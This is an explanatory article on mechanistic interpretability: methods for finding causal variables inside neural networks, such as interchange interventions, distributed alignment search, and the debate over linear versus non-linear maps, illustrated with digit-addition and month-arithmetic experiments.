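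They also tested a larger model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on texts that contradict what it has learned, such as a statement that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature. When the model completed a later sentence about the prize, it followed the text about 60% of the time. Huang and Hahn then replaced the contents of one subspace, with 256 of the 1,536 dimensions, with those from a text about an invented person, and the model followed the original text every time. Replacing the same subspace with contents from a text that disrupted only the copying made no difference. Another subspace, with 64 dimensions, affected the copying but not the use of stored knowledge. Copying from the text and using stored knowledge thus behaved as separate variables, although Huang and Hahn had not specified them in advance.

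However, if two facts usually occur together in ordinary text, their subspaces share information, and the method may merge them even if later layers use the facts for different purposes. The smallest subspaces had 32 dimensions, so a variable with only two or three values would probably have to share a subspace with something else.

### Grouping by effect from the start

The causal partition avoids the problem of h₁ and h₂ because it compares only effects, so it would ignore h₁ however much h₁ varied. But it is hard to apply to a large network. Even if each of the 1,536 activations in a layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B could only be on or off, the layer would have about 10⁴⁶² micro-states at one position in a text. The outcome is a probability for every word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary, and almost any change in the activations alters some of these probabilities slightly. The partition,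 taken literally, would therefore put nearly every micro-state in its own group. The effect also depends on the rest of the text, and many of the patterns an engineer could set never arise in normal use.

Researchers who group by effect therefore narrow the question and estimate the effects cheaply. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, group neurons in the language model Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for one set of prompts at a time. For each neuron they calculate how much each input word contributes to its activation, and how much the neuron contributes to each of the likeliest next words. The second quantity is

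contribution to word j = m × ∂yⱼ/∂m,

where m is the neuron's activation and yⱼ is the model's score for the word. If yⱼ were a linear function of m, this would be exactly how much the score falls when someone sets the neuron to zero. One backward pass through the network gives the gradients of a score for all the neurons, whereas interventions would take a separate run for each neuron.

In this method, two neurons count as similar only if they respond to the same words and push the output the same way. Their similarity is the harmonic mean, 2ab/(a + b), of their input similarity a and effect similarity b, with negative values first replaced by zero. Two neurons with similar inputs (0.9) but opposite effects (−0.5) therefore score 0, whereas an ordinary average of those values would give 0.2. With 64 groups, no pair of neurons within a group had wholly opposite effects, compared with 10.3%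 of pairs under k-means.

Arora and colleagues then tested the groups with real interventions, using a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model normally answers "Austin" with 96.5% probability. Setting a group labelled "Dallas Texas" to zero lowered this to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Without a group for capital cities, the top answer became "Texas", at 93.4%. One would expect these changes if the model first finds the state and then its capital. Most of the other groups had little effect on the top answers by themselves.

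The groups are less distinct than these examples suggest. They scored 0.19 on a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means perfectly separate clusters, and the researchers chose the number of groups by hand. The groups contain neurons rather than states, so someone would still have to define the values of each variable. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) instead groups features that have the same role and name, and tests whether changing a group can redirect the model from one answer to another.

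It may also be possible to improve the compression itself. *When Trees Are Not Enough* (2026) describes a sparse autoencoder that learns a graph of relations between its features during training. The top feature for each concept then had stronger effects when researchers added or removed it, although they had not trained the autoencoder for this. The advantage shrank as they included more features per concept.

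### Changing several features together

If features are separate variables, an experimenter should be able to change one concept without disturbing the others. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested this with sentences generated to vary in voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. The experiments used two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and several types of autoencoder.

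By the usual measures of correlation, most features were informative about only one concept, although each concept was spread over about ten features. Mueller and colleagues then took the feature that correlated best with each concept, set it to five times its highest normal value, and measured the change in every concept at the model's last layer. Their selectivity score is the change in the intended concept divided by the sum of the changes in the others, so a score below 1 means that the side effects together exceeded the intended effect. The average score ranged from 0.25 to 0.84 across twelve combinations of model, autoencoder and training data. In ten of these, every feature tested scored below 1, and the highest score in the other two was 1.29. Because the sum covers several concepts, each side effect could still be smaller than the intended effect.

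When they also changed two features at once, the combined effect was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects, with an R² between 0.98 and 1.00. The features did not interfere with each other, but each one affected several concepts.

Suppose feature u raises sentiment by 2 and tense by 1, while v raises sentiment by 0.5 and tense by 3. Changing both raises sentiment by 2.5 and tense by 4, the sum of their separate effects, but neither feature is a variable for sentiment alone. If the effects also scale with the size of the change, an experimenter can construct one by raising u by 0.545 and lowering v by 0.182, which raises sentiment by 1 and leaves tense unchanged. The experimenter would then be using measured effects to decide how to combine features found by compression.

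This works only where effects add up. Mueller and colleagues tested pairs of features for different concepts, but the effects of features that do the same job may not add up. If the output needs only one of u and v, removing either leaves it unchanged, but removing both changes it. Testing them one at a time would therefore make both seem irrelevant, as would using a gradient if the output has already reached its maximum.

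In *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*, Tomaszewski (2026) examined such cases in a small artificial system whose structure was known in advance. A model learned to predict the effects of interventions from tests on single components and on pairs. Increasing the number of tested pairs from 4 to 56 cut the model's average error on new interventions from 0.0335 to 0.0148. The model reliably found components that could stand in for each other, but not those that mattered only in combination.

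An autoencoder with 65,536 features has about 2.1 billion pairs of features. At a hundred runs per second, testing them all on a single text would take around eight months, so researchers have to choose in advance which pairs to test.

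## Locating a hypothesised variable by swapping activations

Sparse autoencoders and similar methods start from the activations and leave people to work out what each candidate variable means. In another approach, a person first proposes an algorithm with named variables, and a computer then searches the network for activations that behave like them. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this strategy "what-then-where".

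### A network that adds three digits

Suppose a network receives three digits, a, b and c, and outputs their total. One possible algorithm first computes S = a + b and then adds c. An experimenter who suspects that certain units in the middle of the network hold S can test this with an interchange intervention:

1. Run the network on a *source* input, say 6, 1, 5, and record the activations of those units. According to the algorithm, S is 7.
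2. Run the network on a *base* input, say 2, 3, 4, but overwrite the same units with the recorded activations.
3. Run the algorithm on the base input with S set to 7, which gives 7 + 4 = 11.
4. Check whether the network also outputs 11.

The base input adds up to 9 and the source input to 12, so the network can only give the predicted answer, 11, by combining the two. Other answers would suggest other explanations.

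| What the copied units carry | Network's answer |
|---|---|
| nothing that affects the answer | 9 |
| a and b | 11 |
| b and c | 8 |
| a and c | 14 |
| a only | 13 |
| b only | 7 |
| c only | 10 |
| all three digits | 12 |

The test needs inputs for which copying a + b and copying b + c give different outputs. If the source were 6, 1, 8, both would give 11.

Even with good inputs, an answer of 11 does not show that the network has added a and b, because units that store the two digits separately would produce the same answer. To distinguish the two cases, the experimenter can look for a smaller part of the location where a swap changes only a, which would give 13.

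Activations count as "S = 7" if the units have them when a and b add up to 7, whether the digits are 6 and 1 or 3 and 4. If the hypothesis is right, copying any of these activations has the same effect, so setting S to 7 is unambiguous.

*Interchange intervention accuracy* is the proportion of pairs for which the prediction is correct:

accuracy = (number of pairs with N(b, s) = A(b, s)) / (number of pairs).

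Let N(b, s) be the network's output on base input b when the chosen activations are replaced with those from source input s. Let A(b, s) be the algorithm's output on b when the hypothesised variable is set to the value it takes on s. If N(b, s) and A(b, s) match for 100% of the swaps tested, the network and the algorithm are interventionally consistent on those swaps.

A score also needs a baseline, because even if the copied units have no effect, the network gives the predicted answer whenever the two inputs happen to have the same value of S. This happens 6.7% of the time with random digits, but half the time for a variable with two equally common values.

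### Distributed alignment search

Early experiments assigned each variable to its own set of neurons and tried many possible sets. Large networks have too many sets to try, and a network may spread a variable across neurons that also hold other information. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced *distributed alignment search* to deal with both problems.

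The paper illustrates the second problem with a tiny network that computes "p and q". It has two hidden units and answers "true" if their sum is above 1.8. The network's weights rotate the inputs by 20 degrees, so each unit holds a mix of p and q. If the base input is "false, true" and the source input is "true, true", replacing the base's p with the source's should change the answer to "true".

| | First unit | Second unit | Sum | Answer |
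|---|---|---|---|---|
| base | −0.34 | 0.94 | 0.60 | false |
| source | 0.60 | 1.28 | 1.88 | true |
| base, with the first unit copied | 0.60 | 0.94 | 1.54 | false |
| base, with p copied after undoing the rotation | 0.60 | 1.28 | 1.88 | true |

Rotating the activations back by 20 degrees puts p in one coordinate and q in the other, and swapping the coordinate for p then gives the right answer. Copying the first unit without this rotation gives the wrong answer, which misleadingly suggests that the network has no variable for p.

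In a real network nobody knows the right rotation, so the method learns it:

1. The researcher proposes a variable and chooses a layer, a position in the text if the network processes text, and a number of dimensions k.
2. For many pairs of inputs, the algorithm supplies the answer that the network should give after the swap.
3. The computer rotates the activations of both inputs, replaces k of the base's rotated coordinates with the source's, and rotates the result back. The new activation is

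 h_new = h_base + RRᵀ(h_source − h_base),

 where the columns of R are k perpendicular directions of length 1. Everything outside these directions stays as it was in the base.
4. The network continues from the new activation. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the algorithm's answer. Gradient descent adjusts R to reduce this loss and leaves the network's own weights alone.
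5. The researcher repeats the search for other layers, positions and values of k, and compares the accuracies on pairs that the training did not use.

The last step can show where the network computes a variable and where it stops using it. But the target answers come from the proposed algorithm, so the search looks for any subspace that makes the network behave as the hypothesis predicts, whether or not the network normally uses that subspace.

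### The first experiments

Geiger and colleagues tried the method on a reasoning task from psychology. Each input consists of two pairs of objects, and the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. So AABB and ABCD are true, while ABCC is false. They trained small networks that solved the task perfectly, and compared three algorithms that would also solve it. These are the accuracies for a network with 16 units per layer, swapping 8 dimensions:

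| Proposed variables | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| whether each pair matches | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| whether the left pair matches | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| the identity of the first object | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

Sets of individual neurons did worse on the variables in the first row. The best set from a systematic search reached 0.60, and the neurons that most closely matched the learned rotation reached 0.73. The scores are the best of three runs on training data, so they may be slightly high, but the difference is large. The fall after the first layer would make sense if the network had by then combined the two comparisons into an answer.

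They then checked whether the subspace for the left pair stored the objects themselves. They tried a second rotation within that subspace but could not locate the identity of the first object (accuracy was 0.51). The network seems to store only whether the objects match.

The same check gave a different result for BERT, a language model tested on whether one sentence implies another. One subspace appeared to hold whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "mammal", with an accuracy of 1.00. But a second rotation split that subspace into separate representations of the two words, with an accuracy of 0.98. This is like finding that the units for S store a and b separately.

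### How a language model adds months

A language model could answer "What month is six months after August?" in at least two ways. Language models represent months as points around a circle, so the model might move six steps around it. Or it might add 6 and 8 to get 14, then convert 14 to February. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) investigated which method Llama 3.1 8B uses for months, weekdays and hours, with ordinary addition for comparison.

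They used distributed alignment search to locate the starting month, the number of months to add, and the resulting month. For example, copying the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should change the answer to December. Swapping either the starting month or the number of months gave the expected answer more than 95% of the time at the last position in the text, just before the second half of layer 18. Immediately after that layer, accuracy for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, while accuracy for the resulting month reached 100%. The pattern was similar for weekdays, hours and ordinary sums, although each task had its own learned subspace.

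These results show where the model does the calculation, but not whether it stores the month or the sum that determines the month. Copying a stored sum of 14 gives February, just as copying "February" would. So even 100% accuracy does not show that the network uses a variable with 12 values rather than a refinement of it.

Swapping activations between tasks distinguished between the two explanations. When Feucht and colleagues copied activations from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Such swaps worked at least 40% of the time for all three kinds of question, and for months they worked about as often as the model answers correctly without a swap. Copying activations from a question about months into a sum gave the predicted number more than 60% of the time, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114 instead of 14. The model gave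 different answers for 9 and 21, although both correspond to September.

The swaps also help explain some of the model's mistakes. When the model gave the wrong answer to a question such as "twenty months after October", copying its activations into a run on an addition problem still produced the correct total (30 in this example) in 63% of cases. The model had often added correctly and then failed to convert the total into a month.

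This is stronger evidence than the original accuracies, because the training included no swaps between tasks. Other results support the same conclusion. The circle of months becomes detectable at the last position only in layers 22 to 25, after the calculation. In layer 18, Feucht and colleagues found 28 neurons that do the addition for all four tasks. These neurons use patterns that repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers, for example, but none that repeat every 12. Changing the model's answers through these patterns required a scaling factor of 10, so later layers probably rely on other information too.

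### Comparing methods on the same tasks

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark provides fixed models, tasks and pairs of inputs for comparing methods. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, used it to test several ways of dividing activations into candidate dimensions. Distributed alignment search uses the proposed algorithm to construct its dimensions, while the alternatives start with neurons, principal components or sparse autoencoder features and use the algorithm only to select among them. The researchers copied the whole activation as a baseline.

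The table gives the accuracy in the best layer of Llama 3.1 8B for three variables: the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice science question, whether to carry a one when adding two numbers, and the country of a city.

| Dimensions | Answer position | Carry | Country |
|---|---|---|---|
| distributed alignment search | 84% | 65% | 64% |
| selected neurons | 82% | 58% | 59% |
| selected principal components | 83% | 56% | 54% |
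| selected autoencoder features | 67% | 55% | 57% |
| whole activation | 72% | 45% | 53% |

Distributed alignment search did best overall, as expected given the extra information it uses. Sparse autoencoder features were no better than plain neurons.

All the methods did poorly on the carry. In one test, the base is 17 + 25 and the source is 30 + 47. The source has nothing to carry, so a successful swap should change the answer from 42 to 32. In the smaller model, Gemma 2 2B, results were no better than chance. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may have no carry variable, or may encode it in a way that a rotation cannot isolate. The study of months supports the first possibility for Llama, since a model that adds with repeating patterns may not need a separate carry.

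The benchmark also became the basis for an open competition. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that one team entered two methods for locating variables and made significant gains by using few dimensions and non-linear maps. But a more flexible map can score higher without explaining the network better, because the map may perform some of the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

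### The non-linear representation dilemma

A rotation is only one kind of reversible map, and the definition of causal abstraction does not require it. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if any reversible map is allowed, every algorithm for a task fits every network that solves it, under these conditions:

- The possible inputs can be put in a list, even an endless one. Texts and digital images qualify.
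- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some activations lead to each possible answer.
- The network is large enough to give every variable in the algorithm its own unit, in the right order, and has at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues consider these conditions reasonable. They prove that, ignoring rounding, a transformer with random weights almost surely satisfies the second one. The third can fail for language models that cannot produce certain words, but this seems rare.

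The network that adds three digits shows why the theorem holds. Each of its 1,000 possible inputs produces a different activation, so a flexible enough map can give every input a code number and write it into every coordinate. Copying one coordinate from the input 6, 1, 5 into the input 2, 3, 4 then produces a mixture of two code numbers, which identifies both the source and the base. No input produces this mixture, so whoever constructs the map can look up the algorithm's prediction, 11, and assign the mixture to an unused activation for which the network outputs 11.

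A rival algorithm that first computes b + c predicts 8, and a second map can send the same mixture to an activation for which the network outputs 8. Both algorithms then have an accuracy of 100%, regardless of how the network adds. There are always enough activations to do this, because the mixtures are countable and uncountably many activations lead to any given answer.

A rotation cannot treat each mixture separately. In a layer of 16 units, just 120 numbers determine the rotation, and the same rotation has to work for every pair of inputs.

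### Maps that solve the task themselves

The theorem proves only that a suitable map exists. To test whether training can find one, Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment with pairs of objects, using reversible neural networks as maps. With linear maps, which include rotations, accuracy fell in the third layer, as it had in 2023. With the neural-network maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer for the variables describing matching pairs, so it no longer showed where the network compares the objects. The most complex map reached more than 80% accuracy even on an untrained network with random weights.

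The flexible maps did not work for every algorithm. For the identity of the first object, accuracy stayed near 50%. In a follow-up, a map trained on only 1,000 examples scored over 99% on those examples, but with 1.28 million examples, accuracy never rose above 55%. The map was probably too small to handle so many cases separately.

Sutter and colleagues also tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The task was to complete sentences such as "Ann and Ben found a key. Ben gave it to", where the answer is "Ann". The proposed variable records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. Only the two larger models learned this task, yet flexible maps reached 100% accuracy for untrained models of all four sizes. The largest model started to solve the task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map was nearly perfect at every stage of training.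 Linear maps approached that accuracy only once the model was fully trained.

Another test used networks with a known algorithm. Let p, q and r stand for whether each of three pairs of objects matches. The formulas "(p and q) or (q and r)" and "q and (p or r)" always give the same answer, but they have different intermediate variables. Sutter and colleagues trained one network to use the first formula and another to use the second, then tested both formulas on both networks.

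| Formula the network uses | Type of map | Accuracy for that formula | Accuracy for the other formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| (p and q) or (q and r) | linear | about 1.00 | about 0.75 |
| (p and q) or (q and r) | flexible | about 1.00 | nearly 1.00 |
| q and (p or r) | linear | about 1.00 | about 0.65 |
| q and (p or r) | flexible | 1.00 | 1.00 |

This is more troubling than the results for untrained networks, because a researcher can easily tell that a network does not solve a task, but not which of two equivalent formulas it uses.

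### Restricting, testing and weighing the maps

One reply is to allow only linear maps, which identified the right formula in both networks. This restriction relies on the *linear representation hypothesis*, the idea that networks store each piece of information in its own set of directions. The circle of months is compatible with the hypothesis, since a circle lies in a plane that a rotation can isolate. But Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that some networks, including recurrent networks that store sequences, use nonlinear representations. A linear map could miss a real variable in such a network.

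Linear maps can also produce false positives. In 2023, Geiger and colleagues tested their method on untrained networks. Accuracy was at chance for small networks but rose when the hidden layer was far larger than the 16-number input, because a large random layer offers many more directions to choose from. Sutter and colleagues also found linear maps whose accuracy exceeded the network's own accuracy on the task. Makelov, Lange and colleagues showed in 2024 that swapping a subspace can change the output by activating a parallel pathway instead of the intended variable. Others have replied that this conclusion depends on how one evaluates the swap and defines causation.

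Another reply is to test the map on inputs unlike those used to train it. In the main experiment with Pythia, the test sentences were new but could contain names from the map's training data. When Sutter and colleagues tested with none of the training names, even complex maps failed on the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, complex maps remained perfect and linear ones did reasonably well. This weakens the most striking result, since the maps for the untrained model had apparently learned something about particular names.

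However, new inputs solve only part of the problem. In the experiments with pairs of objects, the test inputs were new random examples, but flexible maps still fitted both untrained networks and the wrong formula. Swaps between different tasks, such as sums and months, are a harder test because a map trained on one task cannot learn the answers for the other.

A third option is to weigh the accuracy of a map against its complexity. As the largest Pythia model learned the task, simpler and simpler maps became sufficient, which suggests that training made the variable easier to read. A researcher could therefore report the accuracy of maps of varying complexity and fit the same maps to an untrained copy of the network. If a map does equally well on both networks, its score is weak evidence of what the trained network learned.

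There is no agreed way to trade accuracy against complexity. Researchers had the same debate about *probes*, small models trained to read information from activations, and never settled it. Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear maps for the Pythia models but say they cannot justify this formally. They recommend deciding case by case, depending on whether there is reason to believe the network stores the relevant information linearly.

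### Automating the hypothesis

Most of the automation so far concerns locating a variable. Sutter and colleagues describe two extensions of distributed alignment search. Boundless DAS (2023) learns how many dimensions to swap, and HyperDAS (2025) uses a second neural network to search for a variable's location. Neither was designed to propose the variable. People wrote the algorithms for the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark and for the study of months.

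A computer can choose between algorithms that someone has already written, by fitting a map for each and comparing the accuracies. The two formulas show that this can work with linear maps and fail with flexible ones. A program or a language model could supply more candidates, perhaps thousands. Some might then score well by luck, but a large enough set of held-out test pairs guards against this. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 2,120 random pairs are enough to measure the accuracies of 1,000 candidates to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence in all of them at once. More pairs cannot separate candidates that make the same predictions, such as the resulting month and the sum it is computed from when all the swaps are between questions about months.

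Even small problems have too many candidate variables to list. The digits a and b can form 100 pairs, and an intermediate variable could group these pairs in more than 10¹¹⁵ ways. The rule for the causal partition lets an experimenter avoid this search by copying the activations at one location from every source into every base, then grouping the sources that produce the same answer as each other in every base. For the network that adds three digits, this takes a million runs, or about 17 minutes at a millisecond each. If the location carries only a and b, the 1,000 sources fall into 19 groups, one for each possible value of a + b. If it carries all three digits, they fall into 28 groups, one for each possible total.

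This method finds the variable's values without a hypothesis, but the experimenter has to tell it where to look. Distributed alignment search can find the location, but only once someone has hypothesised the variable. An unsupervised method, such as Huang and Hahn's division into subspaces, could supply the locations instead. A language model has far too many possible inputs to try every pair, so the groups would depend on which texts the experimenter chose. Someone would also have to recognise that 19 groups of digits correspond to a sum.

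Saulus and colleagues' method learns variables and their locations together, which comes closer to full automation. But its clearest success on trained networks so far is finding a variable for whether a number is even, and those networks were very small.
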